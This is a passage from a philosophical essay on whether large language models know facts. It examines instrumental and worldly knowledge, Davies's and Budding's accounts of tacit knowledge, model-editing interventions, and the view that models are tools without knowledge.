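These conditions follow the pattern of truth, belief and justification, but the second and third are weaker than their traditional counterparts. The model doesn't have to be sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or have evidence for it. Albert, who gives the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death while thinking that he is guessing, would meet all three conditions, because something he once learned guides him to the answer.

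The conditions still exclude some correct answers. Suppose a model gives each of ten cities a probability of 0.1, and the program happens to pick the correct one, "Paris". Nothing in the model guided it to that city rather than the other nine, so it fails the second condition. Or suppose a model learned the height of a village bell tower only from one web page, whose writer invented the figure and happened to be right. The model has a state that guides it to a true answer, but copying an invented figure is not a reliable way to produce such a state. A defender of the model might reply that training on web pages is fairly reliable in general. How reliable a process is depends on how narrowly one describes it, and this old problem for reliabilists also applies to Paul's third condition.

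Paul offers the three conditions as necessary but not sufficient, which protects her from some familiar counterexamples. In one, James mistakes a robot for a dog while a real dog is hidden in the same field. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true, guides his answers, and comes from good eyesight. He seems to meet all three conditions without knowing that a dog is there, and Paul does not have to say that he knows it. But this also means that the conditions alone can show only that a model lacks instrumental knowledge, not that it has it. The argument that models have it must rest on the wide range of things they can do, which is where Yildirim and Paul began.

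### Worldly knowledge and its cost

Yildirim and Paul contrast instrumental knowledge with "worldly knowledge", which they think philosophers usually have in mind when they analyse knowing a fact. Someone has worldly knowledge that p only if p concerns real things and processes and the person uses a world model to grasp it. For example, a person who knows that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box on a ball draws on a model of how objects move when forces act on them, so changing the words to "sphere" and "cube" would hardly confuse her.

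By a world model, Yildirim and Paul mean a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world, including what causes what. One way to write this is

r(F(s)) = G(r(s))

where s is a situation, r(s) is its representation, F is what the world does next, and G is the corresponding step inside the model. If s is a box resting on a ball, the world lets the box fall. A world model that starts from a representation of the box on the ball should therefore arrive at a representation of a fallen box. In practice the match will only be approximate.

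The two kinds of knowledge can overlap, and Yildirim and Paul ask how much worldly knowledge a model's instrumental knowledge includes. In machine translation, it may include very little. A program could translate a guidebook well by learning which French phrases go with which English ones, without representing any of the places in it. At the other extreme, a model might predict text about places by representing the places. The training text is far too large for the weights to store word for word, so training has to compress it. Representing what the text describes would be one efficient way to do this, but there are many other ways. Yildirim and Paul admit that the step from prediction to world models takes "a leap of faith", though they are encouraged by a small model that learned to represent an Othello board from lists of moves.

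They expect the outcome to depend on a trade-off, because a detailed world model takes a lot of computation and most tasks don't need one. A rough idea of a slope is enough to tell whether spilt water will run left or right, while predicting its exact path takes a much finer simulation. Training should therefore favour as much worldly knowledge as is useful for the tasks common in the text.

Suppose that a detailed street plan of Paris would reduce a model's average penalty by 0.5 on texts that give walking directions there, and that one text in a million does so. Averaged over all the training text, the gain is 0.0000005. Suppose also that a better grasp of how newspaper reports begin would reduce the penalty by only 0.01, but on one text in a hundred. That gain is 0.0001, or 200 times as large. If the weights have room for only one of these improvements, training will tend to favour the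 second. The model would then know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because that sentence is common, but would do badly if someone asked the way there from an unusual address.

This account plausibly explains why a model might be good at one task and poor at a similar one. It is hard to test because nobody sets the trade-off directly or can easily measure either side of it. If a model succeeds, one can say that the task needed only coarse knowledge, and if it fails, that the task was too rare in training. A fair test would have to specify beforehand how detailed a simulation each question needs and how often similar questions occur in the training text. Yildirim and Paul call for benchmarks that vary both. The account also implies that the trade-off can change, since developers who train models on harder tasks change which tasks are common.

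### Worms, ants and thermostats

Paul's taxonomy of knowers runs from ants and *C. elegans*, a roundworm with some 300 nerve cells, to people and language models. She thinks behaviour alone is too coarse a guide to what a system knows, so the number of questions a system can answer does not settle where it belongs in the taxonomy. For an animal, "guides it to answer p" also has to mean something like "guides it to act as if p", since ants don't answer questions.

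A worm finds food largely by responding to changes in the concentration of chemicals as it moves, which can be reliable without the worm representing where the food is. A desert ant evidently keeps some record of where it is in relation to its nest, which it builds up by walking. After a winding search for food, it heads straight back, and if an experimenter moves it, it walks in the direction that would have been correct from the old place. A language model can explain ant navigation, but the ant may have a little worldly knowledge, of a kind the model lacks, about one small patch of desert. People have both worldly and instrumental knowledge. They know their way around their own towns, and they use remote controls.

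The taxonomy excludes thermostats. Yet when a room is at 17 degrees, a thermostat is in a state that corresponds to the room's being cold. A reliable process produced this state, and the state guides the thermostat to switch on the heating. If acting as if p is enough for an ant, the thermostat appears to meet all three conditions. Paul can still consistently exclude it, since the conditions are only necessary, but she needs another reason to do so.

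The definition in the 2023 preprint gives one possible ground for separating chatbots from thermostats. It says that a system has instrumental knowledge if it can perform tasks across a wide range of domains and can infer from its input which task it faces. A thermostat has only one task, which an engineer chose for it. But breadth comes in degrees, and a worm with a handful of responses is much closer to the thermostat than to the chatbot. Learning might be a better criterion, since worms can learn to approach or avoid a smell and an ordinary thermostat learns nothing. But some newer thermostats learn when a household gets up and adjust the heating to suit, and it would be odd if that software gave them knowledge. Chalmers doesn't have to make the distinction, because he lets even a thermostat have attitudes in a generalised sense. Anyone who wants to count the worm as having knowledge but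 not the thermostat probably needs to appeal to something about living things, and that might also exclude language models.

### Who is using the instrument?

A remote control is separate from its user, who uses it to watch the news and can get up and press the button on the television if the batteries are flat. It is less clear who or what would be the user of next-token prediction.

The person typing the question might be the one using the instrument, but then the knowledge would seem to belong to that person. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply to Yildirim and Paul along these lines in *LLMs don't know anything*, and add that psychologists normally use "instrumental knowledge" to mean a grasp of how one's actions affect outcomes. The user might instead be the whole agent, model and harness together. It can choose between a calculator and a search engine, so it uses instruments in a fairly ordinary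 sense. But those tools are then the instruments, and the model's predictions determine which one is used.

The model itself cannot stop predicting tokens and switch to another method, because everything it does is computing probabilities for tokens. But people sometimes use their own abilities as instruments. Someone who wants to know which letter follows Q may recite the alphabet and listen for the answer. Reciting is one of her abilities, and she uses it for a purpose that belongs to the rest of her. If one part of a network inferred the task and other parts produced words to suit it, the model would be divided in a similar way, and the word "instrument" would have some meaning. The definition does not settle whether networks are divided like this, so experiments are needed to find out.

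The difficulty affects the 2024 definition more than the earlier one. In the preprint, instrumental knowledge was knowledge that a system has in virtue of its abilities, and an ability needs no separate user. It seems better to use that version when the idea of an instrument causes problems. "Instrumental" then means little more than "shown by what the system can do".

### Knowing how to answer

The remote example is a case of knowledge-how, whereas Paul's conditions are about knowing *that* p. She sets aside how the two are related, but a critic can fairly ask whether her account describes a skill and calls it knowledge of a fact.

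A visitor who has learned that button 5 on a remote brings up the news can reliably get the headlines on the screen. He knows a fact about the remote, but he doesn't know what has happened in the world until he watches. Similarly, a model may know how to put "Paris" in the right place in a text. The fact that goes most naturally with this skill is that "Paris" is the word to produce, which is a fact about text. It takes a further step to say that the model knows the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Yildirim and Paul's preprint takes that step by definition. Under this definition, a system shows instrumental knowledge of a proposition if it can produce that proposition when prompted and also has the wider set of abilities.

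Philosophers who think that all knowledge-how is knowledge of facts would not object to the mixture of the two, but they would still have to say which facts the model knows. Piccinini and Hetherington take the opposite view, that knowing that p is a kind of knowing how. It is knowing how to represent the fact that p, ground that representation in the fact, use it to guide action and store traces of it. This makes knowing a fact a skill, but it does not support Paul, because the skill includes grounding. Piccinini and Hetherington also say that nervous systems acquire knowledge by building internal models of their surroundings. Knowledge of this kind is closer to worldly knowledge, and a system that could only produce the right sentence would not have it.

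The critic's charge therefore seems to me too strong in one respect and right in another.

The claim is too strong because a model that answers varied questions about the tower, in many wordings, has more than the visitor's knowledge of one button. It is still true that the label "instrumental knowledge that p" does not specify how much more.

### Formal and functional competence

Paul also relies on the premise that language models lack functional linguistic competence. The term comes from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024), which distinguishes it from formal competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. It includes knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", and that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" although "a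 days" is wrong. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

The distinction rests on evidence about the human brain. The areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or follow computer code. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues infer that good grammar is poor evidence of good thinking, in machines as well as people. In one of their examples, models recognised the correct form of the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too.

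However, they call models' functional competence "spotty", "patchy" and uneven rather than absent, and say that it often depends on further training or added tools. Paul's premise is stronger than the claim in the paper she takes it from. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 preprint, in which she and Yildirim argued that models pick up abilities beyond formal competence even in pretraining.

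More recent work supports the claim that form comes first, at least in fairly small models. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed a model called OLMo 2 through its training. The model passed 80 per cent on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but took at least 300 billion to stay above chance on stories about people with false beliefs, and its results on these remained erratic. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a much narrower gap in Pythia, a family of small models. The largest one tested, with 1.4 billion weights, scored 0.824 on grammar and 0.757 on a mixture of physical common sense, situation tracking and spotting absurdities. The size of this gap means little, because the two scores come from different tests with no human benchmark.

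Neither experiment used models comparable to the strongest of 2026, so neither can show what those models lack. The premise looks least secure for formal reasoning, which Mahowald and colleagues count as functional competence, because developers now train models directly on problems whose answers a computer can check. It may still be fair to call models' functional competence "uneven", but saying that they "lack" it requires evidence from current models.

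Paul could give up the premise and still distinguish functional competence from worldly knowledge. Researchers measure functional competence by what a model does, but worldly knowledge depends on how the model does it. If a model answered every question about balls, boxes and Paris correctly, it would have a great deal of functional competence, but researchers would still have to look inside it to find out whether the answers came from a world model.

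## The view that a model has tacit knowledge in its causal structure

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of English knows its grammar, including rules that few speakers could state and many would not understand if they heard them. He also claimed that people are born knowing a universal grammar, which specifies what all human languages have in common. Philosophers came to call such knowledge "tacit". Martin Davies drew on their debate about it to give an account of what it takes for a neural network to know a rule that nobody wrote into it. Budding argues that language models can meet a slightly relaxed version of his conditions, so a model could tacitly know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

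### Quine's objection

A rule can describe what people do even if they don't know the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations describes her movements correctly, but she doesn't need to know the equations to stay upright. Perhaps the rules of grammar describe speakers in the same way.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what would make one set of rules the right one. He imagined two grammars of English that allow the same infinite set of sentences, an old-fashioned one based on the Latin grammarians and a streamlined one by Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up talking alike. Both grammars "fit" what all the boys say, but each "guides" only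 the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides someone only if it helps cause their behavior and they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them, apart from a few rules they remember from school.

Chomsky's claim requires a rule that guides speakers although they cannot state it. Quine agreed that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, since they can produce any number of new sentences. But he doubted that it made sense to prefer one set of unconscious rules to another that allows the same sentences. One grammar might divide "Anna saw Ben" into "Anna" and "saw Ben", and another into "Anna saw" and "Ben". If both grammars allow the same sentences, judgements about which sentences are good English give no reason to prefer either. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help, because even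 linguists don't know what the question means until they have a test for it.

Quine left open the possibility of such a test. He suggested that speakers might be disposed to accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences, and not others. He wanted linguists to say what evidence would count.

The same problem arises for neural networks. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It may conform to the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but it may equally conform to the rule that slit pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule describes the network better. But the better rule would still describe only the network's behaviour, without identifying what inside the network causes it.

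### Asking what causes the behaviour

In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed a way to meet Quine's demand, using a toy language. Its ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences like "Anna sleeps". A linguist could state what these sentences mean in 100 rules, one for each sentence, or in 21 rules, with ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining a name with a predicate. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, but the theories suggest different things about the speaker.

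Suppose that one state in the speaker's brain produces her understanding of "Anna" wherever the name occurs. If that state is damaged, she should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain the name. She should also be able to learn a new name from a sentence or two and then understand it with all ten predicates. If she instead has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, she could lose "Anna sleeps" and keep "Anna runs". On this proposal, a speaker tacitly knows the rules whose structure matches the causal structure behind her understanding, whether or not she can state them.

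Davies developed the idea and applied it to neural networks in 1990. (Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins use "tacit knowledge" differently, for what people cannot or do not put into words.) In Davies's sense, tacit knowledge lies between conforming to a rule and storing it explicitly. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, as the cyclist's matches the equations. Tacit knowledge also requires something inside the system to do what the rule describes, but the system need not contain the rule as an item a programmer could read, such as an entry in Cyc.

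Finding such a cause takes much interpretation, which raises a question about what "tacit" means. Suppose researchers find the part of a network that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and describe what it does. Budding notes that one could then call the rule explicit, since it was only hard to find. On a stricter reading, a structure is tacit only if nobody could describe what it means, even in principle. On either reading, researchers still have to find out whether the structure exists.

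### Davies's three conditions

Davies sets three conditions for saying that a network tacitly knows a rule.

1. *Semantic description.* The network's inputs and outputs represent something.
2. *Causal systematicity.* Where several pairs of inputs and outputs show a common pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the network leads from those inputs to those outputs.
3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that belong to the pattern share a property that makes the network process them in the same way.

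Budding explains the conditions with an imaginary network that completes prompts about tourist attractions. It has only two possible outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin", and it always gives the correct one.

The requirement of semantic description is easy to satisfy here, because the prompts and city names are words with conventional meanings. This description also supplies the patterns that the second condition requires. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, take a train to" are worded differently, but the right answer to both depends on the tower being in Paris.

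The main condition for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity, which requires a mechanism that Davies calls a causal common factor. The toy network should have one such factor for all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate, and so on. Davies does not require researchers to be able to say what a factor represents, and Budding follows him, although she thinks it would be worth finding out.

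Here "syntactic" refers to the physical properties of an input that determine what the system does with it, not to grammar. A vending machine cannot detect that all one-euro coins have the same value. It can treat them alike only because they also have the same size and weight. Similarly, a network cannot respond directly to the fact that two prompts are about the same tower. To treat them alike on that basis, its representations of them must share some property that affects its processing, as size and weight affect the vending machine's.

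### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose two versions of the toy network have learned to answer the same 200 prompts correctly, 20 about each of ten landmarks. The first has a separate internal unit for each landmark, so every prompt about the Eiffel Tower activates the same unit, which leads to "Paris". The second has memorised the prompts, so a separate path leads from each prompt to its answer.

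In the version with shared units, a researcher changes the Eiffel Tower unit so that it leads to "Berlin". In the memorising version, she makes the same change to the path that begins with "The Eiffel Tower is in".

| Prompt | Both versions before | Shared unit, after | Memorised, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, take a train to | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
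| The Sacré-Cœur is in | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

One change alters 20 answers in the version with shared units but only one in the other. Before the intervention, the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris fitted both versions equally well. The intervention shows that only the version with shared units has an internal cause that corresponds to the rule. Quine asked for this kind of evidence, but he looked for it in what speakers are disposed to do rather than inside the system.

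The unchanged answer about the Sacré-Cœur matters too, because it shows that the researcher didn't just alter whatever produces the word "Paris". That would have changed all 20 answers about the Eiffel Tower, but also the answers about every other landmark in Paris. The memorising version might also have a common cause of saying "Paris". A causal common factor for the fact about the tower has to affect all the prompts that depend on this fact and no others.

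Behavioural tests have some use in a case like this. The memorising version has no path for a prompt it has never seen, so a few new wordings would expose it. But someone could add paths for those wordings, and then for more, until the result was Block's machine with its stored conversations. Davies can deny that this machine has tacit knowledge, however well it converses, because its answers have no common causes of the right kind.

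### Why Davies excluded neural networks

Davies concluded that neural networks of the usual kind do not have tacit knowledge, because they fail the condition of syntactic structure. In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. A neural network typically represents coffee by a pattern of activity across many units, and this pattern varies with context. It may differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and no part of the pattern has to appear in every phrase about coffee. Davies argued that without a shared property, nothing ensures that one mechanism processes all these phrases. The network would then also lack causal systematicity, which tacit knowledge requires.

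This puts an ordinary neural network in the same class as one that has memorised every prompt. That seems wrong, because networks often respond correctly to inputs they were not trained on, and they could hardly do so if they processed each input entirely separately. Either networks generalise without common causes, or the condition requires more sameness than common causes do.

### Closeness in place of identity

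Budding considers the condition too strict. She keeps semantic description and causal systematicity as Davies defined them, but relaxes the requirement of syntactic structure. Inputs with similar meanings no longer have to share an identical pattern, as long as the model represents them by points that are close together.

A model represents words as embeddings, lists of numbers that serve as the coordinates of points. Training tends to put words that occur in similar contexts near each other. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that such words tend to have similar meanings, so closeness between embeddings is a rough guide to closeness in meaning.

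Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose that the Eiffel Tower is at (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) in one prompt and at (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) in another, and that the Brandenburg Gate is at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). The distance between the two points for the Eiffel Tower is

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14

and the distance from the first of them to the Brandenburg Gate is

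√(0.8² + 0² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13

The patterns for the Eiffel Tower are not identical, but they are much more like each other than like the pattern for the gate.

Budding attributes this grouping to the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into numbers. That can't be quite right, because in a standard transformer this layer gives a token the same list of numbers in every sentence, and context makes a difference only from the attention layers onward. "Eiffel" therefore does have a fixed pattern at the embedding layer, which is the kind of pattern Davies thought networks lacked.

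But this is of limited help, because "Eiffel" also occurs in "Gustave Eiffel was born in", where the answer is Dijon, and it is missing from "The tallest structure at the 1889 World's Fair stood in". Any closeness that corresponds to the fact about the tower must arise after the model has combined the words of the prompt. Budding's argument can still hold after this correction, since she also cites evidence that representations at various stages of processing reflect meaning.

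Closeness may not guarantee the causal common factor that Davies wanted from identity. A program could store the 200 prompts as points, each with its own answer, and give any new prompt the nearest point's answer. Because prompts with similar meanings are close together, the program would handle many new wordings correctly. But changing the answer stored with one prompt about the Eiffel Tower would leave the answers to the other 19 the same. The program would therefore meet the relaxed condition without having a causal common factor. Budding describes her version of the condition as functionally equivalent to Davies's, which seems too strong.

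Identity may be a less strict requirement than it sounds. No two one-euro coins weigh exactly the same, and a vending machine accepts any coin whose weight falls within a set range. Falling within that range is a property that all the accepted coins share exactly.

A network can work in the same way. Suppose a unit subtracts the third coordinate of a point from the first, and becomes active if the result is above 0.5. The two points for the Eiffel Tower give 0.8 and 0.7, and the point for the Brandenburg Gate gives −0.8. Both prompts about the tower therefore activate the unit. If the rest of the computation depends only on whether the unit is active, the small differences between the two tower patterns do not affect the output.

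Davies could object that one can draw a boundary around any set of points and call being inside it a shared property. But a boundary counts only if something in the network responds to the whole region inside it, and the program that looks for the nearest stored point has no such component. So closeness helps to explain how different prompts could have a common cause, but only an intervention can show that they do. Budding relies mainly on the editing experiment by Meng and colleagues to show this. She accepts that its results were good but not perfect, which suggests that causal systematicity in a real model is a matter of degree.

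This view depends heavily on interventions, so it matters which ones count as evidence. Budding's November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, bases its criteria on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. An intervention should be "surgical", which in Woodward's theory means roughly that it affects the outcome only through the part being tested. A researcher who simply made the word "Berlin" more probable would also change the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, but would learn nothing about how the model represents the tower.

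The dissertation goes beyond the earlier article in two other ways. It uses the philosopher Rosa Cao's account of representation to say when a pattern of activity is a representation that really explains behaviour, which Davies's conditions don't address. It also assesses two methods that rely on interventions, whereas the article analysed one experiment. Budding finds convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of these methods identifies tacit knowledge in current models.

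### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Many philosophers doubt that states of this kind count as knowledge, even in people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies himself identified three differences between these states and ordinary knowledge. The person cannot bring the states to consciousness, they involve concepts that she has at most tacitly, and they are cut off from the other things she knows.

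Thomas Nagel thought that speakers could overcome the first of these differences. When they see an accurate statement of a rule they have followed for years, they often recognise it as something they knew all along, much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge a hidden motive. Stephen Stich replied that this might work for some rules, but that most rules linguists propose are too abstract and technical for anyone to recognise.

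Evans, who did much to make sense of tacit knowledge, thought the isolation of these states was enough to show that they are not beliefs. A belief, in his view, can serve many projects. If Susie believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide, she may refuse to eat it, keep it away from her friends, serve it to her enemies, or take a spoonful a day in the hope of becoming immune. A laboratory rat that has learned to avoid the soup just avoids it. A speaker's grasp of a rule of grammar looks more like the rat's state than Susie's, since it helps the speaker only with sentences.

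This is a good objection to the claim that a model has tacit knowledge of grammar, but a much weaker one to the claim that it knows facts. Whatever leads a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris may also affect which currency it tells a visitor to bring, which river it puts in a poem about the tower, and which city it leaves out when a teacher asks for three wrong answers to a quiz question. These are different projects even though the model carries them all out by producing text, just as Susie has different projects even though she carries them all out by moving her muscles.

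In an interview with Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology (*ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*), Budding describes a way to test whether a single state lies behind all these outputs. Researchers could change a model so that it places Paris in Italy, and then see whether it also places the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower in Italy. Passing this test requires more than causal systematicity. A model changed to place the tower in Berlin should still place the Louvre in Paris, but one changed to place Paris in Italy should place both landmarks in Italy, because it also represents them as being in Paris. If it did so, that would be evidence that its states combine as beliefs do. Such a model could usually also say where the tower is, so "tacit" would describe only how it stores the fact.

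The objection about concepts is harder to answer. The toy network could meet all three of Davies's conditions, yet all it can do with the word "Paris" is output it. It cannot answer questions such as whether Paris is larger than Berlin or whether cities have mayors, so there is little reason to credit it with the concept of a city. A large language model can answer such questions, but Davies's conditions do not require that ability. Budding acknowledges the worry and sets it aside, because her aim is to explain what models do. In the interview she also accepts that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

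Moving from grammar to facts creates a further problem, because what a network stores about the world can be false. A speaker's internal grammar can hardly be false, since it largely determines what her own version of the language is. But after the intervention that makes the toy network answer "Berlin", one unit is still responsible for all 20 answers about the Eiffel Tower, so the network meets Davies's conditions as well as it did before. It would then tacitly know that the tower is in Berlin, which nobody can know because it is false.

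For such a state to count as knowledge of a fact, the fact must therefore also be true, and probably some further condition must rule out luck. Paul's conditions for instrumental knowledge include both truth and a reliable process, but they put few limits on the state that guides a model to its answer. Requiring this state to be a causal common factor would make her account stricter, because each of the memorising network's 200 separate paths guides it to an answer without being a common factor.

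## The view that a model is a tool and knows nothing

In a short reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu and colleagues compare a language model to a map and an abacus. A map can help someone get home, but it does not know the way, and an abacus does not understand arithmetic. They argue that people need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools themselves have none.

This view goes further than the usual doubts about whether models have evidence or concepts. Someone with those doubts might change her mind about next year's model. Goddu and colleagues think a model isn't the sort of thing that can know or be ignorant, so a more accurate model would still know nothing, just as a more accurate map would.

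People who hold this view give two reasons. The first is that a model does nothing for purposes of its own, and so cannot know anything. The second is that a system that only predicts what comes next cannot understand what causes things to happen, and people's knowledge of the world depends on that understanding. One can accept either claim and reject the other. A system with no aims might still contain a correct account of what causes what, and a rat has many aims but probably little understanding of causes.

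### Whose tasks they are

The agency argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Only an agent can know anything.
2. An agent has tasks of its own.
3. A language model carries out people's tasks and has none of its own.

People use an abacus to work out their debts or a map to get somewhere, but the tools have no such goals themselves. Goddu and colleagues add that a model's answers are true and relevant only by the standards of the people who read them. They conclude that it would be better not to speak of a model as doing anything at all.

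Something can serve other people's purposes and still know things. People breed and train guide dogs for a purpose that no dog has, and a guide dog may still know the way home. The dog also has needs of its own, such as food and rest, and perhaps that is the difference between a dog and a tool. Goddu and colleagues describe human learning as making the differences that people need and want to make in their lives as social, biological organisms. If knowledge requires having needs, Paul would have a reason to say that a worm knows things and a thermostat doesn't. Language models wouldn't know anything either, however well they performed.

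The claim that only agents can know anything needs more support than Goddu and colleagues give it, since the conditions of truth, belief and justification don't involve tasks. The best support probably comes from the nature of belief. If Susie believes that the soup contains cyanide, she may refuse it or serve it to her enemies, depending on what she wants. Suppose that a belief just is a state that combines with wants to produce action. Then something that wants nothing believes nothing, and if knowledge requires belief, it knows nothing either. Cappelen and Dever see a similar connection but reason in the opposite direction, from a model's knowledge to its beliefs and desires. Readers will probably choose between these arguments according to whether they find it harder to accept that ChatGPT doesn't know the capital of France or that it wants something.

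### Cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds a friendlier version of the tool view. She regards large models as cultural technologies, like writing, print, libraries and search engines, which let people use what others have found out. On this view, asking whether a model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is like asking whether the city library knows it.

Unlike the comparison with an abacus, this view explains why a model's answers are so often right. People who knew the answers wrote them down. It also explains why a sensible person might consult a model every day without crediting it with any knowledge. The view accounts less well for things nobody wrote down. The invented names that Lederman and Mahowald studied are a small example, and larger ones have since come from mathematics.

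### New results and borrowed goals

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of systems that runs from AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to the theorem-proving program AlphaProof and its successors. In these systems, a trained network proposes moves or proof steps, an exact checker accepts or rejects them, and the results are used to train the network further. Such systems now prove previously open conjectures. In July 2026, it was also reported that someone had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial functions. A brief calculation is enough to verify the counterexample.

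A map contains what its surveyors knew, but presumably nobody knew this counterexample beforehand, including Fable's makers and the person who typed the prompt. That alone doesn't show that the model knew it. Galileo's telescope revealed moons nobody had known about, and an abacus can produce a sum nobody has worked out before. However, the person with the abacus knows a method that guarantees the right answer, and she uses the beads only to keep her place. In the theorem provers, as Chuma and colleagues point out, something in the weights steers the search, and nobody can state it. If choosing promising steps takes skill, no person involved has that particular skill.

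*The calculator analogy* makes a related point about classrooms. A calculator does only the middle stage of solving a problem, so the student still has to set the problem up and interpret the result. A language model can do all three stages. So can agents built on models, which decide what program to run next, read the result and change their plans if it is bad.

A defender of the tool view can grant all this and still deny that the goals belong to the system. A proof counts as a success because the designers chose a checker and used its verdicts in training. Chuma and colleagues observe that this kind of loop can improve a system on what its test measures but not beyond that. The prover never finds a conjecture dull, and it loses nothing if the proof fails.

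This seems right, but people also get many of their goals from elsewhere, such as evolution or an employer. A clerk who looks for a file only because her manager asked for it still knows where it is when she finds it. Anyone who denies that an agent in the same position knows this has to explain why it matters where the goal came from. The obvious explanation is that believing is linked to wanting, but an agent that drops one plan and tries another to find the file already has something that functions partly as a want.

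### Predicting the lights and changing them

Goddu and colleagues illustrate the causal claim with coloured light that appears on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. Someone watching can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them.

The notation that Judea Pearl introduced for causal reasoning makes the difference exact. Suppose that the traffic light spends the same time on each colour. Then

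P(next colour is green | wall is red) = 1

Now suppose that someone turns the wall red with a torch at a random moment. The traffic light could be at any point in its cycle, so the next colour it throws on the wall is as likely to be yellow or red as green:

P(next colour is green | do(wall is red)) = 1/3

The word "do" marks a change that somebody makes rather than merely observes. Nobody could work out the figure of 1/3 from records of undisturbed evenings alone, because green follows red in all of them. Goddu and colleagues conclude that no amount of prediction from observations can support a grasp of what it is to make something happen.

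Text records experiments as well as passive observations. It is full of reports by people who mixed chemicals or pulled out fuses and wrote down what happened. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment from records alone, as a student might from a textbook of old experiments.

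They built artificial systems with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded what changed. It was then given one variable to maximize and worked out the best change to make. The learning agent trained on many records of this process, learning only to predict the expert's next action. In every system it trained on, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

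The researchers then let the agents run their own experiments on systems where D strongly affected E. Suppose in one of them, raising D by 1 raises E by 3, while raising A by 1 raises E by only 0.5. To make E large, the agents should change D, which had never worked during training. The agents earned close to the best possible reward. Their choices also matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had left E highest.

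Another version had ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never encountered. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. Given a few worked examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the strategy to new cases.

These results count against the claim that *no* amount of prediction could be enough, because the agents were trained only to predict the expert's actions. They also support Goddu and colleagues in one respect, because the agents had to intervene in a new system rather than just observe it. They had learned how to find out what causes what, but they didn't know the causes in a new system before intervening in it. The records also described an expert's interventions, so the agents learned from much richer material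 than lights on a wall.

Goddu and colleagues could reply that the agents had copied a routine without any idea of making something happen. They would then need a test that a child passes and these agents fail. Their account of where the idea comes from doesn't obviously supply one. They say it develops from people's experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions, and a child experiences others' actions only by watching them.

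The causal claim also fits current models less well than those of a few years ago. Goddu and colleagues' example of instrumental knowledge, in the psychologists' sense, is operant conditioning, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Training a theorem prover has the same form, since whether the checker accepts each attempt affects how the network makes the next one. A critic can reply that a network's outputs are not actions, so it has no actions whose effects it could learn, but this reply makes the causal claim depend on the agency claim.

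Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, make a more general reply to the slogan that models only predict tokens. They argue that prediction is how a model learns a language, and that this implies nothing, either for or against the model, about how it can use the language afterwards.

### What experts share without saying it

Michael Polanyi's work suggests another reason to regard a model's output as less than knowledge. He held that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but usually cannot say how. As Chuma and colleagues explain his account, tacit knowing involves attending *from* certain clues *to* the whole they form. A carpenter relies on the feeling of the hammer in her palm while she attends to the nail, and a pianist falters if he starts attending to his fingers.

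For Polanyi this applies to explicit knowledge too, because someone has to understand it and apply it, and does so tacitly. A map of Paris is useless to a person who can't match the lines on it to the streets in front of her. On this account a true sentence on a screen is not yet anyone's knowledge, and the tool view gets some support from a theory that says nothing about machines. (None of this applies to tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.)

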